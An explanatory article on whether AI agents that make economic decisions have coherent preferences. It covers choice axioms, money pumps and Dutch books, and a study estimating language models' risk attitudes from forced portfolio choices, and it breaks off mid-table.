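# Coherence of preferences in AI agents making economic decisions

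## Economic decisions handed to AI agents, and what coherent preferences are

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person or firm, called its principal. Today it usually runs on a large language model. When a task involves money, the agent often has to weigh competing goals, such as return against safety or a low price against quick delivery. Its preferences are coherent if one stable ranking of the options can explain all of its choices. Economists have long tested people for this kind of consistency, and in the 2020s researchers began running similar tests on language models.

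Suppose an investor asks an agent to pick the better of two portfolios for the coming year. Portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely returns scatter around their average) of 10%. Portfolio B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) opens with this example. If the portfolios were equally risky, anyone who prefers higher returns would take B. But B is riskier, so the right choice depends on how much extra return the investor wants for each extra point of risk. B offers 7 more points of return for 10 more points of standard deviation, so an investor content with half a point of return per point of risk should take B, while one who wants a full point should take A.

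The investor never told the agent which of these two people they are. The agent will answer anyway, and its answer will imply a rate of exchange between return and risk, which comes from the model if the principal didn't supply it. Longer instructions help only up to a point because, as Buchanan and Foster argue, no principal can specify in advance what they would want in every decision the agent may face.

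### Where agents advise and where they act

Lenders are among the heavier users of AI agents. Deutsche Bank's technology chief said AI had cut the time to decide on some loans to smaller companies from weeks to minutes (Reuters, *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes*, October 2026). Klivvr, a fintech firm in Egypt, expects that it will soon let agents decide on loans without any human approval (EnterpriseAM, *Can AI promise Egypt's lenders more borrowers and fewer bad loans?*, 2026).

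So far, AI mostly gives advice on saving. By May 2026, people could give ChatGPT access to their financial data and ask for an analysis, but it could not yet move their money (The Decoder, *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*). In trading, the American broker Robinhood made agents that can place orders available to all of its roughly 29 million customers in September (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*).

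Shopping agents can now pay for products as well as search for them. In October, Walmart announced tools that let customers approve every purchase or allow an agent to buy on its own up to a limit such as $50 or $200, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents a payment tool for agents that requires a security check from the user for every purchase. OpenAI expects users eventually to approve whole classes of purchases in advance, within limits they set, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*.

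These products differ in whether a person reviews a decision before it takes effect, which often depends on a default setting. Robinhood requires customers to approve trades by its own agents by default, according to its *Put institutional power to work*. For purchases that agents make with its credit card, customers have to opt in to approval, according to the company's May launch announcement (Robinhood, 2026). In a survey by the identity company Okta, reported in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), 67% of consumers were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase without review, and 31% were likely to.

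Human review catches some bad decisions, but it is a weak check on incoherence. A loan officer who approves files one at a time can miss contradictions between choices that each look reasonable alone. The agent's preferences may also have shaped the file before the officer opens it. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes software that scores and risk-rates corporate borrowers before a banker contacts them, and credit memos that begin as machine drafts. High volume makes review weaker still. The head of Synapse Analytics, which sells lending software, told EnterpriseAM that banks that once approved about 10,000 people a month may end up approving that many in a day. That is a vendor's forecast, but at anything near that pace few files would get a close human reading.

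### How a language model produces a choice

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the network computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws the next token from them:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

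Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the draw is.

Suppose the prompt about the two portfolios ends with the words "I choose Option", and the model gives "B" a logit of 3, "A" a logit of 2, and every other token a logit too low to matter. At a temperature of 1, the model answers B about 73% of the time. At 0.5 it answers B 88% of the time, at 2 it does so 62% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero it always answers B. Temperature changes how often the model picks the answer with the higher logit, but not which answer that is. The gap between the two logits therefore measures how strongly the model favours one answer.

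Buchanan and Foster prove that this procedure is mathematically identical to a random utility model of the kind the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s to analyse human choices. In such a model, each option's utility is a fixed part plus random noise, and the chooser picks the option with the highest total. In a language model, the logit is the fixed part and the temperature sets the size of the noise. Researchers can only estimate the fixed part for human subjects from their choices, but they can read it directly from an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download. The logits of many commercial models aren't available, so researchers ask those models the same question many times and count the answers.

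The identity holds for any set of logits, so it can't show that a model's preferences are coherent. Scores within a single prompt can always be ranked because they are numbers. Contradictions arise between prompts, when a model scores fund X above Y in one question, Y above Z in the next and Z above X in a third. Tests of coherence therefore need many related questions.

The logits in the example are also scores for the letters "A" and "B", and only indirectly for the portfolios they label. A model with a position bias favours an option for its label or its place in the list, which raises one letter's score whichever portfolio it stands for. Researchers can cancel a constant bias by asking each question again with the labels swapped and averaging the two gaps between the portfolios' scores.

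Many current models also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The score of the final letter then depends on that reasoning, which can differ between runs. Buchanan and Foster had their models answer immediately with a single token. Their method therefore measures a model's preference before any deliberation, and an agent that reasons at length might choose differently.

### The conditions for coherence

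Economists usually infer an agent's preferences from its choices and give little weight to how it describes itself. An agent that takes $20 today over $25 next month has revealed a preference for the $20, even if it describes itself as patient. Preferences are coherent if they satisfy a short list of conditions, or axioms, on how they relate to one another.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent violates it if, for example, it can't rank a savings account at 3% against a five-year bond at 4% but doesn't treat them as equally good either. Completeness is hard to test with forced-choice questions, which require the model to name one of the listed options, because a model will name one even if it has no ranking.

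Transitivity means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If it prefers a $300 phone to a $400 one, and the $400 one to a $500 one, it can't choose the $500 phone over the $300 one. An agent whose preferences form a cycle may pay a little for each swap and end up with the item it started with, which economists call a money pump.

The next two axioms concern gambles. Continuity rules out options that are infinitely better or worse than others. If an agent prefers $1,000 to $500 and $500 to nothing, it must value some chance of winning the $1,000, perhaps 60%, exactly as much as a certain $500. An agent breaks the axiom if it would refuse to give up the $500 for any chance short of certainty, even 99.9999%.

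Independence means that mixing two options with the same third outcome, at the same odds, doesn't reverse the preference between them. An agent that prefers $50 in cash to a $60 shop voucher must also prefer a coin toss for the cash to a coin toss for the voucher, if tails pays nothing in both. Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms. The economist Maurice Allais argued in 1953 that sensible people break it when one of the options is a sure gain, and later experiments found that many people do.

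Independence of irrelevant alternatives has a similar name but concerns adding options to the menu. If an agent picks a loan at 6% with no fee over a loan at 5% with a $300 fee, it should still favour the first when the lender adds a third loan at 9% with a $300 fee, which is worse than both. The condition is stricter when choices are probabilistic, because the relative odds must stay the same. An agent that picked the first loan three times as often as the second must still do so after the third is added. A model can favour the first loan both times and still fail this condition if adding the third changes the odds from 3:1 to 10:1.

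Some of these terms have different meanings in research on language models. Buchanan and Foster use "completeness" for the probability that a model gives one of the listed answers rather than a stray token. Their "continuity" requires that, as a portfolio changes step by step from worse than a reference portfolio to better, the model is indifferent between the two at some point. A high score on either measure is useful, but it doesn't establish that the model satisfies the classical axiom of the same name.

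### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences over gambles with known probabilities satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, they can be represented by a utility function. This function gives each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, which also differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

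Conversely, any agent that maximises expected utility satisfies all four axioms. One genuine violation therefore shows that no utility function fits the agent's choices exactly, but no finite number of passed tests can prove that one fits everywhere. An agent can maximise expected utility without calculating any utilities, as long as it chooses as if it did.

The theorem leaves open which utility function an agent should have. For example, an agent might have to choose between a sure $40 and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. If its utility equals the number of dollars, the toss has an expected utility of 50 and the sure sum has 40, so it takes the toss. If its utility is the square root of the number of dollars, the toss has an expected utility of 5 and the sure sum has about 6.3, so it takes the $40. Both agents are coherent, but they would manage the same savings very differently. An agent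 that always preferred less money to more would also be coherent, as would one that ranked funds for a client by the commission they pay the broker.

### Accurate, coherent, stable and faithful

Coherence is one of several things a principal might want from an agent, and it is easy to confuse with the others. An agent is accurate if it correctly answers questions that have a right answer, such as what a loan will cost in total. It is stable if it gives the same answer when someone repeats a question. It is faithful if its choices follow its principal's preferences.

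Most tests of AI ability measure accuracy. Buchanan and Foster argue that a model can reason well and still choose inconsistently, because analysis alone can't settle a choice between worthwhile ends that conflict. An agent might calculate the monthly payments on three mortgages to the cent and still prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. An agent can also have coherent preferences but get a fact wrong, as when it ranks every fund by its return after fees but misreads one of the fees.

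Stability is the easiest of the four to mistake for coherence, partly because it is easy to produce. With the temperature set close to zero, a model will give nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time, even if its preferences are circular (it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A). At a high temperature, a model with a coherent underlying ranking will often name its second choice, and a tester who asks each question only once could mistake the noise for a contradiction.

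An agent can have the other three properties and still fail its principal. An agent that reads every prospectus correctly and always picks the safest portfolio would suit a retired client who lives off the savings, but not a 25-year-old who wants growth and can wait out a crash. The agent can't observe what the client wants. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026), a conceptual paper on agents that buy things for people, points out that such agents rely on proxies: the prompt, earlier conversations, past behaviour and whatever demographic details are available. When these proxies provide little information, the agent is likely to fall back on the model's own default.

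Faithfulness can conflict with coherence, because the principal's own preferences may not be coherent. Someone may refuse to pay $5 for delivery on a $20 order but readily pay it on a $500 order, although the $5 buys the same convenience both times. An agent that copies this habit is faithful to what its principal does. An agent that treats both orders the same way chooses more consistently, but it also decides for its principal which of the two choices was the mistake.

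## How incoherent choices lose money, and when they do not

Suppose an agent manages a client's savings and prefers portfolio A to portfolio B, B to C, and C to A. It holds A. A broker offers to replace A with C for a $10 fee, and the agent accepts because it prefers C. The broker then offers to replace C with B for another $10, and then B with A for another $10, and the agent accepts both times for the same reason. The client now owns the original portfolio and is $30 poorer. The agent's preferences haven't changed, so the broker can repeat the trades.

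Each swap in this money pump is an improvement by the agent's own ranking, and the loss appears only when someone adds up the whole sequence. Philosophers use such cases to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) describes this style of argument as judging attitudes by the choices they lead to. For a household or firm that delegates decisions, the more practical concern is whether its agent will ever meet offers like the broker's.

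### What a money pump needs

A money pump works only if the agent has a stable cycle of preferences, is willing to pay for each swap, doesn't remember or foresee the sequence of swaps, and deals with someone who has found the cycle.

If the agent prefers C to A today but A to C tomorrow, the broker can't plan the next offer. Simple tests don't often find stable cycles in language models. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 in choice experiments designed for people, and the models generally satisfied transitivity. All the violations came from the Chat and Instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions. These versions are also closest to what people use in products.

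To lose money this way, the agent must also value each new portfolio above its current one by more than the fee. If C is worth only $4 more to it than A, it will refuse a $10 swap. The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* points out that payments can't be made arbitrarily small, so an agent with weak enough preferences is immune. This offers little protection in securities trading, where a trade can cost a few cents and a careless agent may ignore the cost. Some apparent pumps are also harmless because the person paying to keep swapping may enjoy it, as a commenter in the thread *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* suggests, but a client whose agent does the swapping doesn't get that enjoyment.

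An agent that can see the account's history could notice that the third offer takes it back to where it started. But a model that begins each task in a new conversation has only the information that the surrounding software provides. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives examples of inconsistent forecasts across separate chats. In one chat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election. In another, it gave a 55% chance that a non-Democrat would win. Suppose an agent used these figures to buy tickets that each pay $100 if the forecast comes true. It would pay $50 for one ticket and $55 for the other, collect $100, and lose $5 whoever won. A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. It exploits incoherent probabilities in the way that a money pump exploits incoherent preferences.

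An agent that knows all three offers in advance can also avoid the money pump by reasoning backwards from the last one. It would swap B for A at the end, so accepting the second offer leads to A at a total cost of $30, while refusing leaves it with C at a cost of $10. It prefers C, so it refuses. The agent makes only the first swap and keeps C, which it prefers to A even after the fee. In a live market, though, an agent rarely knows which offers are coming.

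The last requirement is a counterparty who knows the cycle and can make the offers in the right order. That is difficult on a stock exchange, where traders usually can't choose whom they trade with. It is easier for a merchant who deals directly with shopping agents. The merchant can question a copy of the same model thousands of times, then use any cycle it finds on every customer whose agent runs on that model, whereas a person with cyclic tastes exposes only their own money. Spending limits cap the loss. With a total limit of $200, the $30 pump could run at most six full rounds.

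How much a counterparty can extract depends on the size of the contradiction. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, describes indices of how much money inconsistent spending choices would let someone extract, and Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculate the largest guaranteed profit from betting against models' forecasts. For forecasts that change as news arrives, *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) derives a ceiling on the sure loss:

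maximum share of wealth lost = D / (1 + D)

D is the total variation distance between the model's current forecast and the forecast it expects to hold, on average, after updating. For a yes-or-no event, D is the gap between the two probabilities. Suppose a model gives a share a 60% chance of rising but expects its forecast after tomorrow's news to average 50%. D is 0.1, and the most a bettor can be guaranteed to take is about 9% of the model's wealth. The result doesn't imply that either forecast is inaccurate.

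### Losses without an adversary

Unlike a stable cycle, random inconsistency gives a broker no fixed order of offers that would lead the agent back to where it started. An agent that is nearly indifferent between A and B may pick A on one run and B on the next.

Lowering the temperature reduces this noise but makes a cyclic agent easier to pump. Suppose the agent in the opening example favours each swap by one logit, so at a temperature of 1 it accepts each offer 73% of the time. It accepts all three in a row 39% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 it accepts all three 68% of the time, and near zero it does so nearly every time.

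Noise in an agent's choices also loses money, because the agent sometimes picks the option it ranks lower. If one loan costs $500 more than another and the agent picks the more expensive one 27% of the time, its principal loses an average of $135 per decision. Cutting the error rate to 12% cuts the average loss to $60.

An agent can lose money by switching between equally good options if each switch has a cost. Consider an agent that reviews a $10,000 holding every week and picks at random between two equally good funds. It will switch about 26 times a year. At $10 a switch, the client loses about $260 a year, or 2.6% of the holding, though nobody has tried to exploit the agent. A rule to keep the current fund unless another is clearly better would prevent most of this loss.

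Sellers can exploit noise in an agent's choices by repeating an offer. If the agent accepts a bad offer 5% of the time, a seller who makes it 20 times has a 64% chance of a sale and doesn't need to know anything about the agent's preferences.

A stable cycle can also do harm without any trades. Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* discusses a person with cyclic preferences who chooses once from all three options. Whichever option they take, they prefer one of the others. An agent in this position still has to choose, and the order of the list may decide which option it picks. If it compares A with B and then the winner with C, it ends up with C. If it starts with B and C, it ends up with A, and if it starts with C and A, it ends up with B. The client's portfolio then depends on how a website sorts its funds. A platform that sorts them by commission could profit without learning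 that the agent has a cycle.

### Money pumps for agents that look ahead

An agent with foresight can escape the standard money pump, so philosophers have looked for versions it can't escape. Dougherty designed one in *A Deluxe Money Pump*. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of expected utility theory, offers another, in which the exploiter asks for the money at the start.

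The agent again holds A, and it knows that it will receive up to three offers. It can pay $10 to keep A and end the dealings. If it refuses, it can swap A for B at no charge, which also ends them. If it refuses that too, it can swap A for C. Reasoning backwards, the agent sees that it would accept the last offer because it prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer therefore means getting C, and since it prefers B to C, it would accept B. Refusing the first offer therefore means getting B, so the agent pays the $10 because it prefers A to B by more than that. It knew from the beginning that it could keep A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

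Paying is sensible for an agent that can't count on itself to refuse C later. Gustafsson's argument is against the cyclic preferences that put the agent in this position. Gustafsson raises the loss to more than $1,000,000 by repeating the scheme.

The book also builds money pumps against violations of the independence axiom. Suppose an agent prefers $50 in cash to a $60 shop voucher, but prefers a coin toss for the voucher to a coin toss for the cash. It holds a ticket for the voucher toss. An exploiter offers to swap the voucher for the cash if the agent wins, but will withdraw the offer if the agent pays $1 now. The agent knows it would accept the swap, so its ticket is now in effect a ticket for the cash toss. If it values the voucher toss at over $1 more than the cash toss, it will pay the $1 and be left with the ticket it already had. For violations of continuity, Gustafsson finds only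 a near-pump, in which the exploiter collects a fixed sum but runs a tiny risk of having to give something up.

A common objection is that the agent could plan to refuse every offer and then stick to the plan. Gustafsson replies that it would eventually have to turn down C while preferring it, which is itself irrational. If the agent changes its preferences to keep to the plan, that confirms that something was wrong with the original ones.

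A firm that runs an agent may not care whether the agent is rational in this sense. It can program a rule against paying for a portfolio that the account holds or has recently held. This rule stops the endless rounds, but it doesn't repair the preferences. In the opening example, the agent would pay $20 and end up with B, although it preferred A, which it had at the start.

Gustafsson's argument relies on the principle that if preferences would force an agent into an irrational choice in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. Gustafsson doesn't assume that money pumps are likely or try to show that cyclic preferences have bad effects in practice. How much a cycle will cost a particular client depends on the offers the client's agent actually receives, so the principle isn't enough to predict it.

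### Must an agent rank everything?

Philosophers disagree most about whether this kind of argument can establish completeness. Writers on AI safety have often claimed that, according to certain theorems, an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following a strategy that is worse, by its own preferences, than another it could have followed. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no theorem proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention losses. Dutch book theorems do, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments try to justify the axioms themselves, but they rely on possibly false assumptions about how agents choose.

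An agent with incomplete preferences has gaps in its ranking, which are different from indifference. If an agent is indifferent between two payments of $10, it will prefer whichever one is raised by a dollar. Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, where adding a dollar to the egg might not make the agent prefer it. An investment agent could have a similar gap between fund G, which avoids oil companies, and fund H, which has a higher expected return.

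An exploiter can try to use the gap. The agent holds G and may agree to swap it for H, since it doesn't prefer G. The exploiter then offers G back for $10. If the agent has no preference between keeping H and paying $10 for G, it may accept again, and it will have paid $10 for a fund it already owned. But its preferences only permit these swaps, whereas the agent with the cycle preferred every swap that the broker offered.

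To prevent the loss, Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. After giving up G, the agent would refuse to take G back with a $10 fee and would keep H. Refusing doesn't make the agent worse off by its own preferences, because it doesn't prefer G with the fee to H.

Thornley also proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards. Suppose the policy did require this. The agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X, so the agent must take Z, even though it prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Both remaining options are therefore worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this choice would not have turned X down.

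Gustafsson had already considered such a policy in his book. He concedes that it would block the argument for completeness if rationality required agents to follow it, but denies that rationality does. Once the agent has given up the free version of G, that loss is a sunk cost and gives the agent no reason to refuse a later offer. Without the policy, even a cautious agent with a gap can be exploited by a longer series of offers, in which it pays at the start.

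Thornley's claim, however, is about what advanced artificial agents will do, not what rationality demands of them. Thornley has the better case about what they will do, because a developer can make an agent keep a list of the options it turned down, even if nothing obliges the agent to remember them.

An agent that starts every task afresh can't follow the policy, and the policy can lead to a bad choice when offers arrive without warning. Suppose an agent turns down a $300 flight on Monday and finds on Tuesday that the cheapest seat costs $350. Taken literally, the policy forbids buying it, even if the principal would much rather pay $350 than stay at home. Thornley's proof avoids such cases by assuming that the agent knows its future options.

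The policy also doesn't help an agent with cyclic preferences. Thornley suspects that without completeness, the money-pump arguments for the other axioms fail too. But Gustafsson's argument against cycles doesn't assume completeness, and Thornley's proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive.

Forcing an agent to fill gaps in its preferences can even make it easier to exploit. Suppose it has to rank every pair of options, and it places H above G in one conversation and G with a $10 fee above H in another. Because it also prefers G without the fee to G with it, its preferences now form a cycle. An exploiter can trade it H for G, then G with the fee for H, leaving it with G again and $10 less. An agent that recognised the gap could have asked the client instead of ranking the options itself.

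### Are next-word predictors bound to be exploitable?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024), the philosopher Simon Goldstein makes the stronger claim that anything that chooses by predicting the next word is bound to be exploitable. Goldstein argues that the probabilities it gives will be incoherent, which opens it to a Dutch book, and that its preferences between actions will be intransitive, which opens it to a money pump. Goldstein's reason is that choosing an action for its value is different from choosing the description of an action that is most likely to follow a prompt.

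A model that learns to predict people's choices could acquire cyclic preferences even if every person it learns from is coherent. Suppose it learns from three equally large groups of writers, who rank three portfolios from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of the writers then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so a model that predicts the most common answer to each question will have cyclic preferences. The cycle depends on how the writers disagree. If most of them ranked the portfolios A, B, C, the model would too.

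*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) makes a related argument about probabilities. A language model divides a total probability of 1 among all the strings it could produce, so a sentence and its negation share that total with every other string. In one example, a language has only four strings, and a sentence has probability 1/4 while its negation has probability 0, although one of the two must be true. Suppose an agent used these probabilities to price two tickets, one paying $100 if the sentence is true and the other paying $100 if its negation is true. It would collect $25 for the pair and pay out $100.

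This example treats the probability that a model will produce a sentence as its confidence that the sentence is true, but the two are different. A model whose estimate of the chance of rain is 30% may be almost certain to write "30%", and an agent that bets on the weather would use the 30%. Written forecasts can also be incoherent, as Gemini's election forecasts were, but that incoherence doesn't follow from how the model divides probability among strings.

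A critic of Buchanan and Foster's method could similarly object that output probabilities are not preferences, since a high logit for "B" shows only that "B" is a likely continuation. This matters less to the principal than it seems. If the agent places an order whenever it writes "B", a cycle in what it writes is also a cycle in what it buys, whatever the scores represent.

The distinction matters to anyone who uses a model's stated beliefs to predict its actions. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* compares the probabilities that models give with the actions they choose in diagnosis problems. Andrews reports that in work of this kind by Yamin and colleagues, the stated beliefs didn't fully explain the models' choices.

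The weakest part of Goldstein's argument is the claim that exploitability is unavoidable. A network that produces one token at a time could in principle score A at 3, B at 2 and C at 1 in every question about them, which would make its most likely answers transitive. Proving that exploitability is unavoidable therefore requires a further premise about which text the model has to predict, and developers don't train models only to imitate text. Andrews cites research by Tak and colleagues (2026) that found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but substantially fewer in models that used additional reasoning tokens. This suggests that developers can reduce incoherence, though it doesn't show that they can eliminate it.

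*Dutch books and money pumps* (Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, 2025) showed, according to Andrews, that contradictions in language models' answers can be exploited directly, by constructing Dutch books from incoherent probabilities and money pumps from intransitive rankings. Whether a merchant would find these contradictions, and whether an agent with access to its transaction history would keep accepting the trades, are separate questions.

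Chadwick and colleagues also tried to remove the contradictions by adjusting a model's answers after it gave them. For Gemini's election forecasts, a simple adjustment would be to divide both figures by their total of 105%, which gives about 48% and 52%. An agent that used the corrected figures could no longer lose money on the pair of tickets, whoever won, but it could still lose money on either ticket alone if the forecast was wrong.

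## Estimating a model's attitude to risk from forced choices

Finding contradictions in a model's choices requires asking it many related questions. In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models from six developers such questions about investment risk. They tested whether each model's choices were coherent enough for a utility function to describe them, and they estimated how much extra return each model required to accept extra risk.

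Every prompt gave the expected return and standard deviation of two portfolios, told the model to reply with only A or B, and ended with the words "I choose Option". The next token counted as the model's choice. The portfolios came from a grid of 170, with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, so any change in the choice had to come from the numbers or from the order of the options.

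To estimate attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster read the logits of "A" and "B" directly for seven open-weight models. For the other five, which were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they asked each question 20 times and counted the answers.

### Why sampling a token is a random utility model

A random utility model adds noise to each option's utility and picks the option with the highest total, whereas a language model samples one token from its softmax probabilities. The two procedures produce the same choice probabilities if the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.

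To see why, give each token i the total uᵢ + τεᵢ, where uᵢ is its logit, τ is the temperature and εᵢ is its Gumbel draw. The chance that a Gumbel draw falls below some value x is exp(−exp(−x)). If token i draws ε, it beats token j whenever j's draw is below ε + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ. The draws are independent, so the chance that i beats all its rivals is the product of its chances against each one. Averaging this product over every value that ε could take, weighted by how likely each value is, gives

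P(i) = ∫ exp(−ε) · exp(−K · exp(−ε)) dε = 1/K, where K = Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)

Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(uᵢ/τ) turns it into the softmax formula.

This proof is only about tokens. To connect tokens to portfolios, Buchanan and Foster assume that the logit of a label equals κV plus a constant, where V is the utility of the portfolio the label stands for and κ is a scale that converts utility into logits. The constant is the same for both labels in a prompt, so it cancels when one logit is subtracted from the other. Unlike the softmax identity, the assumption that κ and V stay the same from prompt to prompt could be false.

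### A utility function for portfolios

Buchanan and Foster use the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ is the standard deviation, both in percentage points. It describes an investor who values a return of x at x − βx². The average of x is μ and the average of x² is σ² + μ², which is why both terms appear in the brackets. An investor with a β of zero cares only about the expected return. A positive β means that the investor is risk averse, and a negative β means that the investor seeks risk.

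Under this formula, the logit gap between two portfolios is κ times the difference in their returns, minus κβ times the difference in σ² + μ². Regressing the logit gaps on these two differences therefore recovers κ and β. In Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model from Google, an extra point of return raised a portfolio's score by 1.48 logits if σ² + μ² stayed the same, while an extra unit of σ² + μ² lowered the score by 0.0066 logits. Dividing 0.0066 by 1.48 gives a β of about 0.0045.

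For the closed models, a logistic regression finds the coefficients that make the observed counts of A and B most likely. β is again a ratio of two coefficients, so it doesn't depend on the temperature, which scales both by the same factor. Economists use similar ratios to estimate what people would pay for product features, and *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) applies the method to a language model's willingness to pay.

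If one portfolio has both a higher return and a lower risk, any risk-averse investor will take it, so the choice reveals nothing about β. Buchanan and Foster left such pairs out of the estimation and used an algorithm to select the pairs that best separated the effect of return from the effect of risk. This gave them 680 pairs for the open-weight models and 400 for the closed ones.

### Two portfolios near the tie

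Suppose a client's agent has to choose between a portfolio with a 6% return and a 20% standard deviation and one with an 8% return and a 30% standard deviation. σ² + μ² is 400 + 36 = 436 for the first portfolio and 900 + 64 = 964 for the second. The second portfolio's return is 2 points higher and its σ² + μ² is 528 higher, so the two are equally good when β is 2/528, or about 0.0038.

Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B had the lowest estimated β, 0.0031, so it should prefer the 8% portfolio. Mistral's Ministral 3 8B had the highest, 0.0114, so it should prefer the 6% one. At Ministral's β, the 8% portfolio has a utility of about −3, so it is worse than holding cash that earns nothing.

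How reliably a model acts on such a preference depends on κ. Qwen 3 8B assigns 0.39 more units of utility to the 8% portfolio than to the 6% one. Its κ is 0.31, so the logit gap is only 0.12, and at a temperature of 1 it picks the 8% portfolio 53% of the time. Ministral's preference for the 6% portfolio is ten times as strong as Qwen's in units of utility, but its κ is 0.098, so it picks that portfolio only 60% of the time. Gemma 4 prefers the 6% portfolio by only 0.36 units, but its κ is 1.48, so it picks that portfolio 63% of the time.

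A low κ can make even an easy choice look random. In Buchanan and Foster's opening example, A (5% return, 10% deviation) and B (12% return, 20% deviation) tie at a β of 0.0167. All twelve estimates of β are lower, so every model should prefer B. Based on the estimates, Gemma 4 would pick B more than 99.9% of the time, but Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with a κ of 0.039, would pick it only 53% of the time.

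### Position bias and mirrored questions

These percentages leave out position bias. Option A always came first in Buchanan and Foster's prompts, so a preference for the letter A would look the same as a preference for the first option. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, reports that researchers still dispute which of the two matters more. Buchanan and Foster also tried randomly chosen tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference.

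Asking each question again with the portfolios swapped cancels the bias in either case. The correction takes half the difference between the two results:

corrected gap = ½ × (A's lead over B in the original order − A's lead over B in the swapped order)

Given the same two portfolios, Qwen 3 14B prefers the 8% portfolio by an estimated 0.16 logits, but it also favours whichever option comes first, option A, by an average of 1.38 logits. When the 6% portfolio is A, it leads by 1.38 − 0.16 = 1.22 logits, and the model picks it 77% of the time. When the 8% portfolio is A, it leads by 1.38 + 0.16 = 1.54 logits, and the model picks it 82% of the time. Half the difference between the two leads is (1.22 − 1.54) / 2 = −0.16, where the negative sign means that the model prefers the 8% portfolio.

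The correction gives researchers a cleaner estimate, but it doesn't change the model. An agent that sees the two portfolios only once will usually choose the one listed first, and at a temperature near zero it always will. To protect a client, the agent's software would also have to ask every question in both orders. *GYROval* concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy for models that people access through a company's servers and that return only text.

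Buchanan and Foster measured how often position determines a choice by showing each pair of portfolios in both orders and counting the pairs for which an open-weight model chose the same label both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where the higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios had equal utility. They also write that the models show position bias only when the portfolios are exactly the same, and that the bias therefore has no economic consequence. The 14% figure contradicts this, because in those cases the order of the portfolios determined how much risk the client would take.

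The size of the bias, and even its direction, can depend on the question. Qwen 3 8B favoured the first option by 0.3 logits on the pairs that the algorithm selected, but favoured the second by about 1 logit on pairs drawn at random. Asking each question in both orders still corrects for the bias, provided that it is equally strong in the two orders, but subtracting a single measured value from every answer would not correct for it.

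### Six tests of coherence

Buchanan and Foster scored each model from 0 to 1 on six diagnostics. All twelve models got perfect scores on two of them, continuity (as Buchanan and Foster define it) and monotonicity, the share of pairs in which the model favours a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk.

The table shows the other four, along with the estimates of κ and β:

- Valid answers: what Buchanan and Foster call completeness.
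- Identical options: how evenly the model splits its choices when A and B are the same portfolio. The score is twice the share of the label that it picks less often, so an even split scores 1. Buchanan and Foster call this reflexivity.
- Transitivity: the share of tested chains of three portfolios that didn't form a cycle.
- Irrelevant options: the test of independence of irrelevant alternatives. If adding a third portfolio, worse than both others, changes the odds between them by a factor of F, the score is 2/(1 + F).

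| Model | Valid answers | Identical options | Transitivity | Irrelevant options | κ | β | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.0033 | 0.936 |
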